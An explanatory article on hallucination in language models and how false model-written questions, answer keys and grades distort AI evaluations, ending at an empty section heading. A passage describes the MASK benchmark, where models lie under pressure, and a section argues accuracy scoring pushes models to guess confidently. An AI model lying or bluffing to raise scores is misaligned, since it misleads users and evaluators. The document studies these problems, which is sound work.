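# Hallucination and the Verification of Model-Generated Content in AI Evaluations

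## What counts as a hallucination and where generated text enters an evaluation

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or word-piece. An evaluation tests such a model using a set of questions or tasks, a record of the correct answers, and a method for scoring the model's responses. Developers use the scores to choose between versions of a model, and outsiders use them to judge what a model can do. Writing a large test by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often have one language model write the questions or the answers and another mark the responses. This saves labour, but language models are known to sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts, and using them this way brings that fault into the test.

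In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" to mean a confident, plausible falsehood. They asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong expansions, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". None of the chatbots abstained by saying something like "I don't know".

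That definition leaves out cases where a model misreports a text it was supposed to follow. Evaluations need a definition that covers both kinds of failure, so a hallucination here means a plausible statement by a generative model (one that produces new text or other content) that is false or unsupported by the source it is supposedly based on.

### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

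The source-based sense is the older one. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the source document, even if that part was true. In one of their examples, a model summarized a news article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London and correctly dated the election to 2016, but the article never gave the year. The journalist's own summary, which served as the reference answer, contained the same unsupported year.

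Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, "hallucination" also came to mean falsehood about the world. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps both senses and calls them faithfulness hallucination and factuality hallucination.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows how the two senses differ. A user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true but contradicts the only source the question allows. "Mars" would have been faithful to the document, although false.

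Which answer counts as a hallucination depends on choices made by the test's designer, which Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. The designer names a reference world (a document, a database, the historical record), states which part of it the model can see, and sets a policy for conflicts between sources. Given those choices, each separate factual claim in an output is labelled true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination exactly when at least one claim is labelled false. The answer "Paris" is false if the document is the reference world and overrides everything else, but true if the reference world is the historical record.

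The scheme does not fully cover the older definition. It labels an addition "unknown" if the document neither supports nor contradicts it, as with the year 2016. Maynez and colleagues count such an addition as a hallucination, but Liu and colleagues do not. The two definitions agree only if the designer adds a rule that the document is complete, so that whatever it omits is false.

A check for support and a check for truth can give different results for the same sentence, though two studies differ on how often this happens. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 2,500 pairs of article and one-sentence summary, most of the summaries machine-written. Over 70% of the machine-written summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the material that the systems had added from outside the article was also erroneous. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!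 Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, reported instead that much hallucinated content was true. Both studies used systems far weaker than current ones, so their proportions are a poor guide to what a model would produce today.

This matters in practice to anyone writing test questions. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then the question "Where does Sherlock Holmes live?" The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might mark this wrong, while a researcher in general question answering might mark it right. Adding "according to the passage" to the question would settle the matter. Without those words, the question has two defensible answers, and some sensible responses will be marked wrong whichever one is in the answer key.

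The literature also sorts hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but definitions vary, so readers should check which one a paper uses. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic when it adds material that is not in the input document. Bang and colleagues use the term for output inconsistent with the model's training data, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts their definition. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to output that contradicts either the training data or external reality. The plain phrases "false about the world" and "unsupported by the source" are less likely to be misread.

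### Reasoning slips, outdated facts and lies

Not every false statement from a model arises in the same way, and the differences affect how one would catch it.

In a reasoning slip, the model has the information it needs but gets a step wrong. Kalai and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, and other models went as high as 7. Kalai and colleagues count this as hallucination. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, prefer to separate such cases. They reserve the term "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that asking again may produce a different one. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant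 of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. They treat systematic reasoning failures, and errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, as separate mechanisms. The distinction seems worth keeping for anyone who checks tests, because a person can find a counting error by counting again but needs an outside source to check a birthday.

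Bang and colleagues describe a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo when asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. They don't count this outdated answer as a hallucination because it agrees with what the model had access to. They reason that the true state of the world can be hard to establish and even controversial, while consistency with training data and input is internal to the model. That is a fair point if the aim is to improve the model, but it helps less with a test, because an answer key that names Tokyo will mark "Paris" wrong regardless of why the key is out of date. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) similarly criticizes the terms "factuality" and "faithfulness" for mixing the source of an error with the criterion for judging it. The usual fix for a dated fact is to put the date in the question.

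Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, with the intent that the receiver accept it. Whether a language model believes anything is disputable, so they use a behavioural test. They first put the model under pressure to misstate a fact, for instance in a press statement. Then they ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. If the statement made under pressure differs from that belief, they count it as a lie, whether or not the belief is true. They score accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) distinguishes lies from errors more crudely, by comparing how often a model answers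 falsely when asked plainly with how often it does so when a prompt supplies a motive to lie.

Some errors fall between these categories because the model has signs of uncertainty available but guesses anyway, since training has rewarded guessing. Liu and colleagues call this an incentive error and distinguish it from hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues consider it close to the core of hallucination. Under the definition used here, a wrong guess counts as a hallucination because the statement is plausible and false.

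### The parts of an evaluation item

An evaluation item is one unit of a test. Liu and colleagues illustrate hallucination with a model that wrongly answers "Haruki Murakami" to the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" As an evaluation item, this example would have the following parts.

- The question, or in other tests a task, is what the tested model receives.
- The answer key is the answer, or set of tests, that the evaluation treats as correct. Here it should read "Jon Fosse".
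- The rationale is an explanation of why the key is correct, for example that the official record of the prize lists Fosse for 2023. Many items have none.
- The scoring rule turns a response into points: one point for naming Fosse, say, and none for any other response, "I don't know" included.

The answer key is a record of the ground truth, the fact of the matter, and it can be wrong. People who work with evaluations often use "key" and "ground truth" interchangeably, which is harmless as long as every key is right. When a model generates the keys, this habit hides the cases where a key differs from the ground truth, which are the errors a check is meant to find.

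Real items can be more elaborate. Each example in the benchmark by Ren and colleagues consists of a proposition with a blank, the true value of the blank, a prompt that pressures the model to misstate that value, and neutral prompts that draw out the model's belief.

### Where a model may have written the text

The evaluation pipeline is the series of steps from writing items to reporting a score. A generator, the model that writes the content to be checked, can supply text at several of these steps, and the damage from a single false statement depends on where it enters.

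The falsehood may be in the question, as in "In which year did Haruki Murakami win the Nobel Prize in Literature?" No correct year exists. If the answer key contains a year, a response that rejects the premise will lose the point, and one that accepts it may earn it. Some false premises are deliberate. Bang and colleagues ask about things that do not exist to test whether a model declines to describe them, and their key counts the refusal as correct. Generated questions can also harm an evaluation without being false. Ren and colleagues avoided model-written prompts because placeholder names such as "Alice, Charlie, and Bob" might reveal that the situation is a test.

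A falsehood in the answer key makes an item penalize correct answers and reward answers that repeat the falsehood. If the key reads "Murakami" when the correct answer is "Fosse", every model that answers "Fosse" loses a point and every model that makes the same mistake as the generator gains one. The error affects every model tested until the key is corrected. A scoring rule can also contain a falsehood, for instance by requiring responses to mention a co-winner who does not exist.

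In programming tests, the answer key is usually a set of test cases, each of which pairs an input with the output a correct program should return. If a task asks for a program that counts the letter D in a word, and a generated test case expects 2 for DEEPSEEK, every correct program will fail because it returns 1.

A false rationale affects the score directly only if the scoring uses it. It can still mislead a reviewer, who may approve the answer key after reading a fluent explanation for "Murakami". A model that receives the rationale as grading guidance may apply it to every response.

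Some evaluations test a model over a whole conversation, with a second language model playing the user. For example, the simulated user might be a customer who wants a refund for an order placed on 3 May. If it gives the date as 13 May, the tested model may search the records, find nothing and refuse, and the evaluation will count a failure that the tested model did not cause. Reading the dataset beforehand would not reveal this error, because the simulated user introduces it during the conversation. The error may also occur with one tested model but not another, so that the two in effect take different tests.

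Finally, a model may assign the grade. Ren and colleagues use a model judge, a language model that grades responses, to extract the value each response assigns to the proposition. They compare the values with ordinary code because they found a judge unreliable at making the comparison. On 150 examples, their automated pipeline agreed with hand labels 86.4% of the time. An error of this kind occurred in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, whose method groups answers by meaning. It put "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" into separate groups, although the question was simply when a television service had launched, and so flagged a good answer as a likely confabulation. A false grade changes the mark of only one response, unlike an error in the answer key, which affects every model tested. But a judge with a consistent bias, such as towards longer answers, would shift many marks in the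 same direction.

### Verifiers and their two kinds of mistake

Keeping false statements out of an evaluation requires a verifier, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output, such as a program that runs test cases, a model judge, or a person with a reference book. The output may be a generated item being considered for a dataset or a tested model's response being graded.

A verifier can make two kinds of error. In the table, each letter is the number of outputs in that cell, and "right" and "wrong" refer to the ground truth, whether or not anyone has established it.

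| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | correct acceptance (a) | false rejection (b) |
| Output is wrong | false acceptance (c) | correct rejection (d) |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, c/(c + d). The false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects, b/(a + b). Residual error is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, c/(a + c).

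The false acceptance rate and residual error are easy to confuse because both have c as the numerator. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. Residual error is the share of the final dataset that is wrong, and it depends heavily on how many wrong outputs went in. A verifier that accepts everything has a false rejection rate of zero but leaves the dataset as bad as it was, while one that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but leaves no dataset.

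A verifier's overall accuracy cannot replace these rates because it combines both kinds of error. The 86.4% agreement above, for example, does not show whether the judge made more false acceptances or false rejections. For a proof, Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a verifier that accepts a statement when the model assigns it a probability above a threshold. They measure its misclassification rate on a mixture of half valid statements and half errors, so that rate is the plain average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The equal split simplifies the mathematics, but real datasets rarely have one, and the two mistakes rarely do equal harm, since a false rejection wastes a good question while a false acceptance puts a wrong answer into the test's key.

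In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, a generator writes 1,000 questions, each with an answer key, and 200 of the keys are false. The questions are clear and answerable, so the false keys are the only errors. The people who ordered the questions do not know how many keys are false, or which. Before they test any model on the set, a verifier will accept or reject each question together with its key.

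## Why models trained on true text still produce falsehoods

Training text contains errors, and models repeat some of them, which may explain some of the 200 false keys among the 1,000 generated questions. Cleaning the text would not prevent every false key, because a model trained only on true sentences can still produce false ones. This results from what developers optimize in the first stage of training.

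### Fitting a distribution to text

In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust a model until it predicts the next word well across a huge collection of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive word in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so a next-word predictor also defines a probability distribution over complete texts. The model generates text by sampling from that distribution.

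The usual training objective is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log q(x) over the training texts x, where q(x) is the probability the model gives to x. The loss on a text is small if the model gave it a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. To avoid very large losses, a model therefore has to give some probability to every plausible text, even when nothing it has learned determines which one is true.

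*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the problem with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is making good predictions. But a model that composes whole sentences of this kind from likely words will nearly always produce false ones.

Some researchers attribute falsehoods to generating text one word at a time, since a model may begin a sentence that it cannot complete accurately. Kalai and Vempala accept that this could matter for models with limited computation, but they reject it as a statistical explanation because any distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions.

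### Generating compared with judging

A model can avoid all errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by reciting true training texts word for word, but a model that does either fits the distribution of text badly. Kalai and colleagues proved in a 2025 preprint that a model with a good fit will make errors. Their proof relates generating statements to a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid.

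The result needs a few definitions.

- V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- p is the distribution that the training text comes from. It gives errors no probability at all, so the training text is entirely true.
- q is the model's own distribution. The error rate is the total probability that q gives to E, or in other words the share of the model's output that is false.
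- The misclassification rate comes from a judging test. Half of the test statements come from p, and the other half are errors picked from E with equal probability. The model's probabilities serve as the judge: a statement x passes if q(x) is above 1/|E| and fails otherwise.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold 1/|E| and the share of the training distribution that does.

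For every model q, Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

This is the version without prompts, a corollary of the paper's Theorem 1, which covers responses to prompts. In the theorem, |V| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any one prompt, and |E| becomes the smallest number of erroneous ones.

Twice the misclassification rate equals the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate. If the judge accepts 10% of the errors and rejects 20% of the true statements, the model's error rate when it generates text must be at least 30% minus the two correction terms.

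The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The first kind is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, and the judge accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's misclassification rate.

The true statements that the judge rejects make up some share b of the training distribution and contribute b/2 to the misclassification rate. The model's output matches the training distribution at the threshold to within δ, so at least b − δ of that output also lies below the threshold. At most |V| true statements lie below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for no more than |V|/|E| of the output. The remainder, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, is false. Adding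 the two parts gives the bound.

### An unknown birthday

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

For any such question there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. "I don't know" is also a valid response, so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. Suppose the training text always gives a date for birthdays but never mentions this person, and the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates. Each date then has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore correctly rejects every wrong date but also rejects the true one, so the misclassification rate is one half. The model gives no response a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × ½ − 2/364, or 99.5%,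 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

Poor calibration makes it possible for a model to avoid errors, but does not by itself prevent them. In this example, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Because the training text never contains "I don't know" as an answer about birthdays, the model is as badly calibrated as it could be (δ = 1), and the bound falls below zero, so it does not rule out any error rate. A model that answers "1 January" for everyone also has a δ close to 1, but it is wrong about 364 of every 365 people.

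The argument therefore depends on δ being small after pretraining. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. δ measures the mismatch at only one threshold, so a small δ is a much weaker condition than calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining should lead to a small δ. Suppose we multiply every probability above the threshold by some factor, then rescale so that the total is still one. If δ is not zero, a factor slightly above or below one will reduce the cross-entropy loss. When δ is sizeable, training should find this simple adjustment if the model is flexible enough to make it.

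There is some evidence that reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which developers reward preferred outputs, worsens calibration. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration over the options A to D differs from calibration over free text.

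### Facts that appear only once

A model's training text provides an estimate of how often the model will encounter an unknown birthday. Suppose the text contains 100 statements of birthdays, 80 about people whose birthdays appear repeatedly, such as Einstein, and 20 about people whose birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. Alan Turing's estimator takes the share of items seen exactly once as the probability that the next item will be new. By that estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about someone new.

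A calibrated model has to guess the birthdays of people it has never encountered, and nearly all of its guesses will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such people there are from the share of birthday facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20%, they conclude, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model may still have memorized every birthday that appeared once, since the errors concern the people it has never encountered.

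The full theorem subtracts some terms from the 20%. With N training examples, there is at least a 99% probability that the error rate is at least the once-seen share minus 2/|E|, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus δ. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum for birthdays is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible, because a calibrated model can have an error rate near the once-seen share if it memorizes every fact it has seen and, on the rest, abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise guesses evenly.

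The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, so no pattern in the data helps to predict it. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but arithmetic does not, because a model can learn the rule.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result for a model that generates statements without a prompt and never abstains. They assumed that each training document contains at most one arbitrary fact and no falsehoods, and that no unseen statement is far more probable than the average unseen one. Under these assumptions, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data minus the model's miscalibration, with small corrections. The 2025 paper extends the analysis to prompts and "I don't know" responses, and treats the earlier result as a case of its general comparison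 between generating statements and judging whether they are valid.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem explains only some hallucinations. If half of all posts about who ate what and where appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the posts it writes on that subject. Authors and indexes repeat the titles of published articles in many places, so the theorem gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references, even though invented references were among the best-known hallucinations when Kalai and Vempala wrote. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. They also see no clear statistical reason for a model to misreport a document it has been given, since checking against the document could filter out the mistakes.

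Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of once-seen facts, starting from about zero. They then deliberately miscalibrated their models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. In some cases this cut hallucination by half, most clearly where once-seen facts were common. Both effects are in the direction the theory predicts, but the corpus held only about 5,000 examples, so their sizes are weak evidence of how large the effects would be in a commercial model.

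### Errors where a pattern exists

Arbitrary facts are one source of misclassification. Another is a model that cannot represent a pattern that exists. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so the model cannot tell them apart. If the two are equally common, it will be wrong at least half of the time, however much correct text it was trained on.

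"Why Language Models Hallucinate" similarly attributes the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK to the model receiving the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spells out the word and reliably counts the Ds correctly. A better model can eliminate this type of error, but no improvement in reasoning will recover a birthday that never appeared in the training text.

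The main bound is weak for questions with few possible answers. A true-or-false question has one valid answer and one error, so |V|/|E| equals 1 and the bound rules out nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions with C choices and no option to abstain. The error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can reach at any threshold. The trigram figure comes from this second bound, with C equal to 2 and a lowest misclassification rate of one half.

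### Breadth against accuracy

A second line of theory concerns what a generator can learn from an unlimited supply of true examples, and does not rely on calibration. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) treat the truth as an unknown set K of valid strings, which belongs to a known list of candidate sets. The generator sees random examples from K and must produce new ones. It is consistent if, with enough examples, it stops producing anything outside K. It has breadth if it can eventually produce every member of K it has not yet seen.

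A hypothetical example with numbers instead of sentences shows why the two goals conflict. Suppose that K is either all the whole numbers or all of them except one, and the generator does not know which. After a million examples, the number 7,000,003 has not appeared. It may be the excluded number or may not have come up yet. If the generator includes it, it risks an error, and if it leaves it out, it risks omitting a valid number. More examples will show that many other numbers are valid, but there will always be some that have not appeared.

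Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown that consistency alone is achievable for any countable list of candidates. Their generator gave up breadth to achieve it, and they asked whether a generator could have both. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this is impossible for most interesting lists. The impossibility holds whenever no procedure could eventually identify the true candidate from examples, as in the case above. It applies to every generator for which a computer can decide whether a given string is among its possible outputs, including all models that write one word-piece at a time.

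The conflict goes away if the generator also receives negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid. In the made-up case, the forbidden number would eventually appear with that label. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback after pretraining, since such feedback includes examples of what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

Their definition of breadth is very strict because it requires the generator to cover every unseen truth. They show that allowing it to miss a finite number of truths does not help if its range of output eventually settles. However, they report later work by Kleinberg and Fan Wei on an algorithm that in the limit makes no errors and still covers a non-trivial fraction of K. These results describe what happens as the number of examples grows without end, so they do not give an error rate for a real model. They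 do suggest a trade-off between accuracy and variety, which people usually want in a set of test questions.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the stronger claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. In its formal world, every input has one correct output, given by a function f that a computer could in principle calculate. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f on at least one input.

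The proof uses diagonalization, Georg Cantor's technique for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. The rows of a table list all the models at every stage of their training, and the columns list all possible inputs. The function f is defined so that its answer to the first input differs from the first model's, its answer to the second input differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model in the table is therefore wrong about at least one input. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

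The mathematics is sound, but Xu and colleagues' conclusion is broader than the proof supports. They construct f specifically to defeat the models in the list, which shows that for any model, there is some possible truth it would get wrong. The proof does not establish that the facts people ask about have that form, and even infinitely many errors may affect only a tiny share of the questions people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes that last position in its title, and classes another inevitability proof, based on the halting problem, as essentially a diagonal argument too.

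Xu and colleagues also list tasks that existing models cannot do. One is to write out every string of length n from a two-character alphabet, which means more than a billion strings when n is 30. But producing an incomplete list is a very different failure from confidently stating a false birthday.

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A system that answers only from a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they state that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it is uncertain. Their theorem is consistent with this, since it implies only that a model without errors must be miscalibrated.

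The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Xu and colleagues grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge. Their claim concerns a general problem solver that eventually has to answer questions beyond its training examples, while Kalai and colleagues describe a system that may decline any question. The second description seems more useful in practice because it shifts the question from whether a model can avoid hallucinating to how many useful answers it must give up to do so, which for the database and calculator is nearly all of them.

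### Requests for new, rare or difficult questions

None of these theorems directly explains the 200 false keys. The lower bounds of Kalai and colleagues apply to pretrained, calibrated models, but the models used to write test questions have usually been trained further. That training reduces hallucination but also weakens calibration, so the bounds no longer guarantee a minimum number of errors. Many errors survive it, partly because most tests give no credit for answers that express uncertainty. The errors probably still concentrate on facts that were rare or absent in the training text, since those facts remain hard to get right even after further training.

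Unlike a model that answers questions, a model that writes them can choose the subject. If asked for any 1,000 questions, it could stick to capital cities and chemical symbols. A request for new, rare or difficult questions limits that choice, because existing tests are likely to cover the best-known facts already, and one common way to make a factual question difficult is to ask about something obscure. Such a request would therefore push the model towards the facts for which it has the least support. Requiring exactly 1,000 questions adds to the pressure, because the model can't return fewer.

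That is an inference from the theory, not something the theorems prove. Kalai and Vempala similarly expect hallucination to be more likely when prompts come from a different distribution than the training data, and Kalai and colleagues list unusual prompts among the causes of error.

The effect could be large. Suppose, with invented rates, that the generator gives a false key to 10% of questions about familiar facts and 60% of questions about obscure ones. A set of 800 familiar and 200 obscure questions would have 80 + 120 = 200 false keys, as in the running example. If a request for harder material changed the mix to 400 familiar and 600 obscure questions, the set would have 40 + 360 = 400 false keys, even though the generator's error rate on each kind of question stayed the same.

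Some ways of asking for novelty or difficulty should avoid much of this. A question can combine two familiar facts in a way that no earlier test has. A long calculation can be hard for the tested model even though a program works out the key. The generator can also write from an obscure document it is given, so that it does not have to produce the fact from memory. A researcher could test the inference by asking one generator for common facts and for rare ones, having people check every key against an outside source, and comparing the shares of false keys.

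## Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Training after pretraining could teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked for a birthday it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often learn to guess instead, because most of the tests developers compete on measure accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Under that measure, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero.

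### The expected score of a guess

Let p be the probability that a model's best answer is right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, answering has an expected score of p and abstaining has an expected score of zero, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. A random guess at a birthday has p = 1/365. Over 3,650 unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses should get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, which puts it about 10 points ahead of a model that always abstains.

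Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining on any test that marks every response 0 or 1 and gives abstentions 0. Whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer, some response has a chance of earning the point, while an abstention has none. The result also covers models that can search the web, because a wrong guess still scores the same as an abstention when the search finds no answer.

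A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs L points, while "I don't know" still earns zero. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call this threshold t. With L = 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with L = 9 it is 90%. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering when L is 3, but loses a full point on average when L is 9.

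A test designer can also choose the threshold t first and calculate the penalty as L = t/(1 − t). (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Small penalties for wrong answers can leave an incentive to guess. On a question with four options, a penalty of one third of a point reduces the expected score of a blind guess to zero, but a model that can rule out even one option still gains by guessing among the other three.

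### What an accuracy score hides

SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions, each with a single correct answer. Kalai and colleagues use it to compare two OpenAI models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini. The first three columns of the table give the models' results as percentages. The other columns give the points per 100 questions that each model would have earned under different penalties. For comparison, the table also includes a model that always abstains.

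| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 | −212 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 | −651 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of about one twenty-fifth of a point per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. The penalised scores are somewhat unfair to both models, because neither had a chance to adapt to a penalty, but the negative scores at L = 1 show that both were wrong more often than right.

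Accuracy can also fall when a developer adds a useful safeguard. Suppose a developer asks a model every question twice and has it abstain if the two answers disagree. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the model alone gets 400 right and 600 wrong. The safeguard withholds 300 of the wrong answers and 40 of the right ones. This halves the number of wrong answers, but accuracy falls from 40% to 36%. If each wrong answer loses L = 1 point, the score rises from −200 to 60.

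Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, where a model's software fix has to pass a set of tests. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses from 1 to 10. But under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response that contains a hallucination. Language models do some or all of the marking in four of the ten benchmarks, so a confident wrong answer may occasionally earn credit.

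The survey establishes what these tests reward. The evidence that this reward makes models guess is weaker. Developers do have an incentive to raise accuracy scores, since they advertise them and use them to choose between versions of a model. But gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of SimpleQA when the same scoreboards dominated, so a developer can evidently train against the incentive and lose only a little accuracy.

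### Stating the penalty in the question

Standardized exams such as India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT have deducted points for wrong answers, and some hallucination tests do too. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the test's instructions, which is known as an open rubric, and applying it in popular benchmarks rather than only in specialist hallucination tests. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

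Kalai and colleagues argue for stating the penalty for wrong answers because a hidden one forces developers to pick a level of caution in advance. A model tuned to answer only when it is at least 50% confident will do well if the hidden penalty is 1 and badly if it is 9, so no single model is best on every test unless it is always right. If the instructions give the penalty, one model can adapt to each test. An examiner can then run the same questions with several penalties and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises, and whether its remaining answers are right often enough. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and it does not require the model to report a probability.

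The table above compares two different models, so it cannot isolate the effect of the instructions. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the experiment code for the group's 2026 paper, puts all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four frontier models under different instructions about abstaining. Because the models and questions stay the same, any change in a model's score comes from the instruction or from chance.

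Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories in their proposal (right, wrong and "I don't know") are crude. The categories leave out hedged answers and requests for clarification, and they don't distinguish a biography with one wrong date from one that is mostly invented. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does in actual use, but that harm varies so much between users and applications that Kalai and colleagues settle for somewhat arbitrary thresholds.

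Two further problems seem at least as serious. People who use a chatbot rarely state a penalty, so a model could learn to avoid guessing when a prompt states one and still guess the rest of the time. A model also can't follow the rule unless it can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right half of the time will still give them at L = 3.

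Penalties also make false answer keys distort scores more. Suppose a tested model gives the true answer to every one of the 1,000 generated questions, 200 of which have false keys. Accuracy scoring gives it 800 points. With L = 3 it gets 800 − 600 = 200 points, and with L = 9 it gets 800 − 1,800 = −1,000, far below a model that never answers. If the model were told that a fifth of the keys were false but not which ones, its best strategy at L = 9 would be to abstain on every question, since even an answer certain to be true would have only an 80% chance of being marked right. An open rubric therefore needs a more accurate answer key than accuracy scoring does.

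Some test publishers now withhold credit for hallucinations in tests of ordinary work. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes its version of a legal benchmark by the firm Harvey on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. In this version, a document that meets every marking criterion earns nothing if it contains a material hallucination. This rule removes the reward for a bluff that happens to satisfy the criteria, but a bluff still scores no worse than handing in nothing, because both earn zero.

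### HalluHard: checking the citation and the claim

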